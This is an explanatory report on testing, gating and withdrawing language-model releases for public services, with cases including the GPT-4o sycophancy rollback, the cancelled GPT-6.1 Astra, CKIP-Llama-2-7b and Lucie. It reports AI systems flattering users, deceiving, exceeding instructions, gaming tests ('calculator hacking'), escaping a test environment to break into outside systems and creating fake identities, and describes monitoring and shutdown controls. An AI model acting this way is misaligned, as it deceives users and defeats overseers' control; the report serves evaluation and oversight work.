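For a 95 percent chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If graders recognise only half of the faults they read, the rate they can detect is *p*/2, and they need about twice as many answers.

| Share of answers with the fault | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | If graders notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 19 |
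| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when testers find no faults in *n* answers. The 95 percent bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. For small *p*, this is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If testers find no faults in 300 answers, the bound is about 1 percent, which would be 100 severe errors a day on a service that answers 10,000 questions daily. If graders miss half the faults, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

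A gate that allows no severe errors in the test sample will also stop some good models. If the sponsor requires 2,995 answers without a severe error, a model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail 95 percent of the time, as intended, but a model with one-tenth that error rate will still fail about 26 percent of the time. If developers change the model to correct a fault, the earlier version's answers no longer count towards the 2,995.

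Comparing the error rates of two versions takes far more answers than seeing a fault once. Suppose the old version makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the new version in 2 of every 1,000. An operator would need about 23,500 graded answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Few public bodies could grade so many by hand. It makes more sense to set a fixed limit on the rate of rare, severe errors and compare versions only on common problems, such as slow or incomplete answers.

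### Where the method strains for language models

Advice on canary releases for language models is easier to find than evidence. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied canaries formally for models whose inputs are changing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5 to 10 percent of traffic to a new prompt for 24 to 48 hours while watching response times, error rates and user feedback. On a service with 10,000 questions a day, the new prompt would produce 500 to 2,000 answers in that time. A fault that affects 1 answer in 1,000 would have a 39 to 86 percent chance of occurring at least once, and those measures might not reveal it.

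User feedback is a weak substitute for grading because people who ask for a deadline usually don't know the right one. They may also prefer worse answers. Users in OpenAI's live comparison tests liked the 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using a reasoning model to find faults from users' responses. That could catch answers that annoy or confuse users, but not wrong answers that they believe. Grading 2,995 answers at three minutes each would take a specialist about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

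#### Different users and clustered faults

The users in a canary release represent the public only if the operator chooses them at random from the public. A government that starts with civil servants or volunteers may get well-phrased questions from people who know the official terms, and few from people who are in debt or struggle with the language. An unrepresentative group can still expose faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after limited use exposed failures that its tests had missed. But if staff find few faults in a trial, the operator learns little about how often the public will meet them.

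Faults also cluster by topic. Suppose questions about a carer's benefit make up 1 percent of traffic, and the chatbot gets 10 percent of them badly wrong. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so testers who draw questions at random from real traffic need 2,995 answers, as before. They need only 29 if they suspect this topic and test it separately. But if they test only topics on a list and the list omits this one, they won't find the fault however many answers they check.

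Testers also can't enlarge a sample by repeating questions. If a model always gives wrong answers to the same 0.1 percent of questions, asking it 300 different questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers but only a 26 percent chance of finding the fault, because each repeat gives the same result as the first attempt. Repetition does help with questions that the model gets wrong only occasionally, so testers need both a wide range of questions and some repeats.

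*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own fault probability. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Much of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, which a small trial may not include.

The team's method estimates how bad those questions will be. It measures the probability of a fault for each test question, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest questions, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the team fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. When the team used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of its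 misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

This is more informative than a clean sample, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release gate. In tests of the single riskiest question, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The misuse tests used machine-written attempts to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and errors about benefits may follow a different pattern. The method also assumes the test questions resemble the ones the public will ask.

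#### Testing without exposing users

In shadow testing, an operator runs a new version in the background. The system sends it a copy of each request and records its reply without showing it to users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow testing for high-risk uses, followed by a limited release with stopping criteria set in advance. The method suits a chatbot that replaces an older one or drafts answers alongside human staff.

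It works less well for long conversations, because users wrote their later messages in response to the old version's replies. However, when Williams and colleagues replayed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. Their replays predicted large changes well, but across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour their forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

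Their 21-fold error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is another reason to test the finished service and not just the model.

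#### Faults that take weeks to notice

Some faults take longer to find and fix than an ordinary canary release lasts. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change after 34 days. A change on 26 March contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and Anthropic took 15 days to fix it. On 16 April the company added a prompt instruction to keep replies short, then removed it four days later when a broader test showed a 3 percent drop in performance.

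Anthropic had tested the prompt instruction internally for several weeks without seeing a problem. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got through code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general decline, and engineers at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Google warns that overlapping canaries can cause this kind of confusion. Anthropic has since promised longer waiting periods, broader tests and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

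Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often see when code fails. A wrong answer about a pension may go unnoticed for much longer, and no operator can keep every update in a canary release until such errors surface. But an operator can keep a small random group on the old version for several weeks after everyone else has moved to the new one, and continue grading answers from both. If the vendor is about to retire the old version, the operator loses that comparison and has to rely on fixed limits for severe errors.

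## How OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update in 2025 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks. The company suggested using it to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write convincing articles about things that never happened, such as the history of bears in space, and to cite papers that did not exist. Meta closed the demonstration after about three days but left the model's weights available to researchers.

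OpenAI later made two release decisions that affected far more people. In April 2025 it reversed a GPT-4o update that ChatGPT users already had, and in September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public had not seen.

### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, and OpenAI updated it several times a year. For each update, developers tested several changes separately, combined them into a single model and checked the result. Automated tests measured its skill in mathematics, programming and conversation. Experienced staff chatted with it to see how it behaved. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, a small number of users tried it while the company recorded their ratings, preferences and habits.

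A bad result on the safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI also measured how often its models invented facts or deceived users, but it says it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

The April update did well on the automated tests, and users in the live comparison liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the update.

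The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The live comparison also counted thumbs ratings, so it partly measured how well the model had learned to please users. A larger trial would have reduced random error but not this bias. A benefits department would make the same mistake if it adjusted a chatbot to raise satisfaction scores and then used those scores to decide whether to release it.

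OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff saw the problem over the weekend and rolled the model back on 28 and 29 April, so some people had the update for roughly five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the model fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful ideas.

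In its first, short account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), an outside software developer, called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of a service outage. There OpenAI admitted that launching had been the wrong decision and changed its rules. Invented facts, deception, unreliability or problems with personality could now block a launch, even if the live comparison looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or the testers' judgement. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers.

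OpenAI did not announce the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future. A department whose chatbot runs on a company's model needs these announcements to know when to repeat its own tests.

Flattery can cause severe errors in a benefits service. A claimant might write, "I have until the end of March to appeal, don't I?" and the chatbot might agree when the deadline is in February. Testers can check for this by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a false assumption, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model agreed with one false assumption in ten, 29 pairs of questions would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. The test is easy to run, but testers have to think of including it.

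### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, especially at completing tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet safety standards in internal testing, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

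Those standards concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly when the company tested its alignment. Compared with earlier models, it showed a stronger tendency to deceive and was more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task. The second fault was closely tied to the improvement OpenAI wanted. In a statement quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Jain said the model had become more persistent, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

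Jackson gives no scores or pass mark, so readers can't tell how narrowly the model failed. The best guide to the likely tests is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the previous model, published 25 days before the cancellation. Its tests cover whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and is honest with users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also replayed its own staff's programming sessions to forecast misbehaviour, much as Williams and colleagues had replayed ChatGPT conversations. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research, also ran alignment tests.

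OpenAI itself made the decision to cancel. Under its usual procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group can examine release decisions, and a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Jain explained the decision publicly, but Jackson does not name the person or committee that made it. A public body should record who makes such a decision, as CMS did when its Administrator signed the temporary authorisation for HealthCare.gov.

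#### How much the cancellation proves

OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 poor results on such tests helped stop the launch of a flagship model the day before the company's developer conference. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. The gate blocked the launch despite the timing and the risk of losing users, which is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o rollback.

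But the company also had newer reasons for caution. In July its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had since paused some of its training, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the 2025 rules contributed to the cancellation and how much these events did.

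Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company earns more by having the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe to release. The same objection applies to a ministry that builds a model and then approves its own release, since a delay could also hurt the minister who announced the model. The Auditor General of Canada's remedy for Phoenix, an independent review that goes directly to the head of the department, would also help here.

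Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also left GPT-6 Astra in use. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but that it also attacked targets it had described as real. An operator that keeps an older version as a fallback should therefore run the new tests on that version too, because it may otherwise roll back to a model that would fail them.

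### The November post and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current procedure. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model starts in an isolated research environment, then goes to OpenAI's staff for ordinary work, and finally to the public. Before each move, a safety review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient.

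OpenAI treats the move from research to staff use as a large increase in risk, because the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and source code. Staff use also serves as a test, in which software monitors everything the models do and OpenAI reviews the alerts for changes in behaviour before a public release. OpenAI also sends its most capable models to outside testers.

For research, OpenAI has built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the machines that run the model, so it can stop the model even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the control fails, the models stop too. A public body that hosts its own model could copy this design, although few public chatbots would need such speed.

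On 20 September, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff stopped the run only after two and a half hours. The withdrawal criterion has to specify when the person on duty should use the switch, or the decision can take much longer than the shutdown.

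GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation. Jackson reported that OpenAI had said it would keep the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 and work on the faults. If GPT-6.2 Astra uses that base model, OpenAI had to repeat only the later, quicker stage of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, includes a section on deception, along with assessments of dangerous capabilities and of the model's use inside the company.

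Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing replies. OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements to the model, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). That may well be true, but late changes are a weakness in any release gate because they can introduce faults as well as remove them. A public sponsor could set a date after which any change to the model, prompt or filters sends the whole service back through the gate. CMS set a similar date for HealthCare.gov's second year.

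### What happened when the US government intervened in June 2026

Companies can also lose control of a release. AFP reported in *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) that by 26 June 2026, Anthropic had shut off all access to models it had already deployed because it could not reliably apply a US restriction on foreign nationals. The shutdown also cut off American customers.

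The Trump administration had also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI limited the first release to the United States. On 8 July it announced that the public would get the new models the next day, according to AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

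The public therefore waited about two weeks for OpenAI's new models, and OpenAI's customers could keep using the existing ones in the meantime. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost models that they may already have built into their products. The length of OpenAI's delay is no guide to how long they went without them.

These events complicate Jackson's proposal for government control of releases. A government can stop a model that a company would prefer to sell, but an order at short notice can also take working services offline. Rules that gave operators time to move their users would reduce that damage, except when the danger was too urgent to allow a delay.

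#### What a public service should have ready

A public service that runs on a company's model can lose access to that model, however carefully the department tested it. Britain's GOV.UK Chat, for instance, runs on Anthropic's Claude. To an American company, almost everyone who uses a British government service is a foreign national. A contract requiring six months' notice before a model is retired helps with ordinary version changes, but the supplier must still obey an order from its own government.

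The department needs a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier, and preferably one that the same order could not block.

| Fallback | If the company withdraws one model | If an order covers several American companies | What the department needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same company | Works if the company still offers it | Fails if the order covers it | Up-to-date tests of the older model |
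| A model from a second American company | Works | May fail | A second contract and a second set of tests |
| An open-weight model on machines in the department's own country | Works | Works with a copy already downloaded | Machines, trained staff and a full set of tests |
| A search page that shows official passages without using a language model | Works | Works | A searchable copy of the official guidance |
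| Telephone line and ordinary web pages | Work | Work | Enough staff to answer the calls |

A second American supplier is not a fully independent backup, since US restrictions affected both OpenAI and Anthropic in June. An open-weight model protects against such restrictions because nobody can recall a copy the department already holds.

Substitute models also need testing, because a system prompt written for one model may work badly with another, and the new model will make different mistakes. Specialists would have to grade thousands more answers and repeat much of the work whenever the department changed the prompt or documents. For many services the search page is the more sensible choice. It is less convenient because users have to read the guidance themselves, but it avoids the risk of a model inventing a deadline.

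Telephone lines also need spare capacity. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and, when it is taken offline, one in five of those questions becomes a five-minute call. The 2,000 calls would take about 167 hours a day, the full working time of 24 advisers.

Hilton's advice to practise rollbacks also applies to losing a supplier. Every few months, the department could switch to its fallback for an hour at a quiet time to see whether it works. The exercise would reveal expired passwords, missing documents and staff who don't know whom to call, which are much easier to fix before an emergency.

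### What a public body can copy from OpenAI

Blocking criteria are easy to copy, including OpenAI's rule that testers' judgement can stop a launch. It is harder to decide how much judgement is enough. If one objection can block a release, nothing may ever launch, but if the project's managers can dismiss every objection, the rule has no effect. A workable rule would be that if two of five specialists independently object, the launch waits until the official who makes the go/no-go decision has answered them in writing. Under such a rule, OpenAI would at least have had to explain in April 2025 why it trusted users' ratings more than its own testers.

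Any department could also publish a post-mortem. OpenAI published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update four days after the rollback began. By September 2026 the company had made such disclosures more routine. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

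Voluntary disclosure has limits, however. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data. A department that buys a model should require its supplier to report such incidents within a fixed number of hours. It should also have someone outside the project decide whether to publish its own post-mortems, since a project team that has embarrassed its minister will be reluctant to do so.

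A body that hosts its own model can easily keep an older version ready if it pays for storage and occasional testing, but a department that buys access depends on its supplier to keep one.

Most public bodies can't match OpenAI's traffic. If OpenAI had tried the update on one weekly user in a thousand, the trial would have included half a million people, though OpenAI has said only that the number was small. A canary release of a public body's chatbot might collect a few hundred answers a day. But OpenAI's traffic did little to prevent the GPT-4o mistake, because the live comparison measured whether people liked the answers. The traffic was most useful after the launch, when feedback from a huge number of users helped OpenAI recognise the fault within two days. A smaller service would need staff to read a sample of conversations every day for the first few weeks after a launch.

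Public bodies may also lack people who have tested enough language models to sense when a new version is slightly off. Outside testers can supply some of that experience, and in Britain one such group already works for the government. Departments do have their own specialists. A benefits adviser may not notice that a model has become more flattering, but is far more likely than an AI engineer to notice that it has agreed with a wrong appeal deadline.

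## Two state-backed chat models withdrawn within days, CKIP-Llama-2-7b and Lucie

Two publicly backed projects, both smaller than OpenAI, released chat models whose faults any user could see, unlike the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was subtle enough for expert testers to let through. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, withdrew CKIP-Llama-2-7b after it gave China's national day as Taiwan's. In January 2025 the French software company Linagora closed the chat site for its model Lucie two days after opening it. Academia Sinica, a public body, built and hosted its own model, whereas the French state funded Lucie but Linagora ran the site and could switch it off.

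### CKIP-Llama-2-7b in Taiwan

Taiwan writes Chinese in traditional characters, while mainland China uses simplified ones. A researcher at Academia Sinica's Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab wanted a model that handled traditional characters better. The researcher took the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, trained it further on Chinese text, and put a trial version on the lab's website.

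Many users began by asking about Taiwan. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) and a later article by Global Voices, a network of writers and translators, reported these answers:

| Question | The model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| When is National Day? | 1 October | 10 October |
| Who is our country's leader? | Xi Jinping | Tsai Ing-wen, president at the time |
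| What is the national anthem? | "March of the Volunteers", China's anthem | The anthem of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name |
| Who created you? | Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | The CKIP Lab |

The model also gave its nationality as Chinese. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that when users asked about the constitution, the model described that of the People's Republic of China. Academia Sinica took the model down on 9 October, the day before Taiwan's National Day.

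China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwanese politicians took the answers seriously. Fan Yun, a legislator from the ruling party, called the episode a matter of information security and "cognitive warfare". Sean Liao, a politician from the more Beijing-friendly Kuomintang, worried that Chinese data was entering Taiwan's systems unnoticed.

#### Where the answers came from

Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, said the researcher had saved time by converting training data from simplified Chinese to traditional characters. Some of the data came from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project, a collection of example questions and answers for training chatbots.

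Converting simplified characters to traditional ones changes how a text looks but not its content. Suppose a training example asks when "our" National Day is and gives 1 October as the answer, which is correct if the writer is in Shanghai. After conversion, the example looks as if it was written in Taipei, where that answer is wrong. The conversion also hides the problem from anyone checking the data, because simplified characters would have shown immediately where the text came from.

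Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, gave the Taipei Times (2023) a slightly different explanation, blaming Chinese web content that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2 itself. Radio Free Asia mentions another possible route, since the model was also partly based on Atom-7b, a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2.

The model's description of its origins suggests that Llama 2 was not the main source of the problem. Its answer named two Shanghai institutions as its creators and gave 2023 as its birthday, but Meta's general training text for Llama 2 stops in September 2022. Developers also typically include chatbot self-introductions in the example dialogues they use to train assistants. That answer, at least, therefore more likely came from the later additions.

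A simple keyword filter could have removed such introductions. Lucie's developers used one to delete example dialogues in which the assistant appeared as ChatGPT, Gemma, Llama or another model. The same method would not have fixed the date of National Day, because developers have to anticipate an error to choose keywords for it.

The cause matters less for a release gate than for the repair, because asking the model "When is National Day?" exposes the fault whichever data set it came from.

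#### Whether the questions were fair

The researcher in charge told reporters that CKIP-Llama-2-7b was not designed to answer questions about the anthem, National Day or the constitution, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations", or invented answers. Academia Sinica said the model could generate analyses of people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties. It added that the model was an individual researcher's work, not an official product, and was not meant as a Taiwanese ChatGPT.

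CKIP-Llama-2-7b's answers were consistent with one another and would all have been right in China. "Hallucination" is therefore a poor description of what happened, since an invented answer might have given any date.

The argument about purpose is stronger, but Academia Sinica had advertised the model for much more than history. A Taipei Times editorial (2023) lists question-and-answer systems, customer service, translation and teaching Chinese among the claimed uses. Release tests have to cover every use a sponsor claims, since a shop in Taipei that used the model for customer service might have given people the wrong date for a closure.

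The lab could have limited the trial to its real purpose by replacing the open text box with a page that accepted only the name of a Ming or Qing figure and returned an analysis. Historians would still have been able to judge the work, and nobody could have asked the model about the president.

Six questions would have been enough to stop the launch: the four in the table, one about the model's nationality and one about the constitution. Even if the model had answered each wrong only half the time, independently of the others, there would have been a 98 percent chance of at least one wrong answer from asking all six once. The best people to write such a list are outside the project. A schoolteacher or a receptionist at the academy, told only that this was a new Taiwanese chatbot, would probably have asked about Taiwan within minutes, as the public did.

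#### What Academia Sinica changed

Liao said the researcher had been in a hurry and, "in the spirit of open source software", had released a program before fully testing it and asked everyone to help test it. By this account, one researcher decided to put the model online. The academy said the model was not an official product, but this did little to distance the academy from it, because the model was on the academy's website and came from one of its laboratories.

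Liao promised an audit mechanism, and Academia Sinica said it would set up a task force to prevent similar mistakes. That is a sensible response to the lack of a go/no-go decision, provided the check stays narrow. Many of the academy's researchers publish experimental software, and a committee that reviewed all of it would slow them down for little benefit. The academy could require approval only when a researcher wants to open a chat page to the public under the academy's name.

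### How Taiwan tested and released TAIDE

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, the government's science funding body, had already been developing an official model, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), since April 2023, and Lee was on the team. TAIDE also began with Llama 2. Its developers used only local text for the further training, drawn from the government, newspapers, universities, research papers and Taiwanese publishers, according to Global Voices.

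The council released TAIDE-LX-7B on 15 April 2024, six months after Academia Sinica withdrew its model. At an event reported by the NCHC, Taiwan's national supercomputing centre, the council's chair thanked partners in industry, universities and research institutes for checking that TAIDE was usable. Outside organisations tried TAIDE on their own work, which did not happen with CKIP-Llama-2-7b before its public release, though the chair's remarks are little evidence of how strict the checks were.

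TAIDE's first users also differed from the people who tried the CKIP model. More than ten manufacturers and several public agencies and research groups were soon building systems with TAIDE, according to the Taipei Times' *NSTC releases new AI language model*. Possible uses included language lessons, farming advice and customer service at banks. An organisation that builds a product on a model can test the model for that use before customers see its answers. The council promised to keep adjusting TAIDE in response to comments.

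Local data reduces but does not eliminate the risk of Chinese answers, because Llama 2 had already learned from text the council did not choose. The risk also returns with each new base model. Soon after the first release, the council issued a version based on Llama 3, and its minister, Wu Tsung-tsong, praised the team for finishing the training in only four days. Training that corrected one model may work less well on the next, so the team would have had to ask about National Day again, though repeating a list of six questions takes only minutes.

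### Lucie in France

Linagora leads OpenLLM France, a group of companies and public researchers that wanted an open model with a better command of French. In slides from February 2024, Linagora (2024) promised Lucie for that April. The chat site, lucie.chat, opened nine months later, on Thursday 23 January 2025.

The state's role in Lucie was easy to overestimate. France 2030, President Macron's €54 billion investment programme, was funding further work on the model, but OpenLLM-France (2025) dates the start of that funded project to 21 January, two days before the site opened, so the grant can hardly have produced the model on the site. By then the state had mainly contributed time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, and the help of public researchers. The developers used about 500,000 chip-hours there, one-twelfth of what Apertus, the Swiss public model, needed. Renting that much computing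 time at $2 to $3 an hour would have cost $1 million to $1.5 million.

Linagora's publicity made Lucie sound grander. A statement on 3 January described the logo, a woman in a blue, white and red shawl, as showing Lucie's "sovereign French personality". Macron was due to host a global AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. There is no evidence that the summit determined the launch date, but it made a French chatbot more newsworthy and its failure more embarrassing.

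#### Two days online

Users soon posted Lucie's mistakes on social media. It multiplied 5 by (3+2) and got 17, which is the result if the brackets are ignored. It gave the square root of a goat as one and described cow's eggs as a healthy source of protein, according to Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*. It estimated the weight of the holes in a Gruyère cheese at 10 to 20 grams. In *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, Sugy (2025) reported for the newspaper Le Figaro that Lucie would also talk like Adolf Hitler if a user asked.

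Lucie failed in different ways. The questions about goats and cow's eggs were trick questions, and a user who asks one already knows that the premise is absurd. A wrong sum is worse because a child might believe it. The Hitler imitation was a failure of safeguards, not knowledge. Developers usually prevent such answers through further training, the system prompt or output filters, and a few hours of red-teaming would have shown that Lucie's safeguards were inadequate.

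France 2030 had told Linagora to concentrate on educational uses, and Éduscol Lettres, an account on X run by the education ministry, announced that Lucie was open to the public and should be adapted for education during 2025. But the developers said the ministry was not yet a partner in the project. The ministry had therefore promoted a model it did not control and, as far as the developers' statement indicates, had not helped test. A ministry can avoid this by treating its own announcements as part of the release and holding them until the official responsible has seen the test results.

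Linagora closed the site on Saturday 25 January. It had planned a month-long experiment, according to Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). In a statement that evening, the company called Lucie an academic research project and said it had been carried away by enthusiasm. It had known that Lucie's instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, was incomplete, but had wrongly thought it could open the site anyway. It also knew that Lucie reasoned poorly and admitted that it should have told users.

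Sugy reports that Linagora attributed Lucie's limits partly to its reliance on French, open-source data. This part of the explanation is less convincing. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025), a page from the state agency that provides researchers with computing time, describes a model trained on as much English as French, so a shortage of English does not explain why Lucie could not multiply by five.

#### Which version the public used

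OpenLLM France had published a base model, Lucie-7B, and several instruct models built on it. The site probably served the first general instruct model, Lucie-7B-Instruct. The European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie* dates that model's replacement, version 1.1, to February 2025, after the site had closed. The dates alone do not show which model the site used, because a third instruct model, trained on human-written examples, also exists. But the developers trained Lucie-7B-Instruct partly on prompts about Lucie itself, which would make sense for a public chatbot with that name.

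Most of its other examples were answers written by ChatGPT and Google's Gemma. In OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct*, a description published with the weights, the developers say they had not optimised the model for mathematics or trained it to write code. They suggest that others could improve these skills through more training, including on people's preferences between answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can read this first, but Linagora has admitted that visitors to lucie.chat had no equivalent warning.

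#### What the developers' own measurements showed

In their technical paper on the model, the developers write that they had not set out to make an all-purpose chat assistant like ChatGPT. They also say they lacked the resources for alignment, the later training that makes a model's answers more helpful and less harmful. The paper covers version 1.1, so the team completed it after the site had closed, and some of this may be hindsight. Still, these statements are hard to reconcile with a site that looked to the public like a French ChatGPT.

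The base model had scored 23.5 percent on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics word problems. Version 1.1 scored about 43 percent. Although a base model's score is only a rough guide to how a chatbot made from it will perform, a score below 25 percent was a reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic before inviting the public to use it.

Ten problems would have been enough for a release gate. If the gate required eight correct answers out of ten problems drawn at random from GSM8K, a model that gets 23.5 percent of such problems right would pass about 3 times in 10,000 attempts. Version 1.1, the replacement, would pass about 2 times in 100. It was a clear improvement but no more suitable as a public mathematics tutor.

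Instead of waiting for a model that could pass, Linagora could have launched Lucie as a tool for writing and summarising French and told users not to rely on its arithmetic. Lucie was respectable compared with similar models. The developers' 2025 slides rate their instruct model as better at mathematics than Llama 2, competitive with a model from the French company Mistral, and worse than Llama 3.1. Users in January 2025, however, were comparing it with the ChatGPT of the time.

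#### The site closed and the weights stayed public

Linagora ended the public demonstration and left the weights online, as Meta had done with Galactica. Lucie-7B-Instruct was still available in September 2025, when its page showed 907 downloads in the previous month and listed several compressed versions and one fine-tuned version. OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM* collection, which contains the models, was still public in August 2026.

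Removing Lucie's weights would not have recalled existing copies, and there was little reason to remove them. People who download and run a 7-billion-parameter model usually know what a research model is and can read the model card, whereas those who laughed at lucie.chat mostly knew only that the government had backed it. However, a school or town council could still have downloaded the first version and put it behind a new website. A notice on the first version's page recommending version 1.1 would reduce that risk with very little effort.

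### The case for releasing early

Both teams said they had released unfinished models on purpose. Many open-source programmers do this with good reason, because other researchers can inspect the work, find faults and build on it while the developers can still change direction. A small team cannot think of every question, and in Taiwan the public found within days a fault that the researcher had not looked for. The academy changed course before any business is known to have relied on the model.

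The harm to users also appears to have been slight. Nobody needed Lucie to claim a benefit, and readers were unlikely to act on its answer about cow's eggs. Sabatou, a far-right member of parliament, complained in a written question, *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, about missing filters and what he saw as sympathy for communism, but he accepted that such errors were usual for an AI at the test stage. He also claimed that programmers had written the bias into Lucie's code. Language models get such tendencies mainly from their training data, and Lucie's developers had published much of that data, so critics could examine it.

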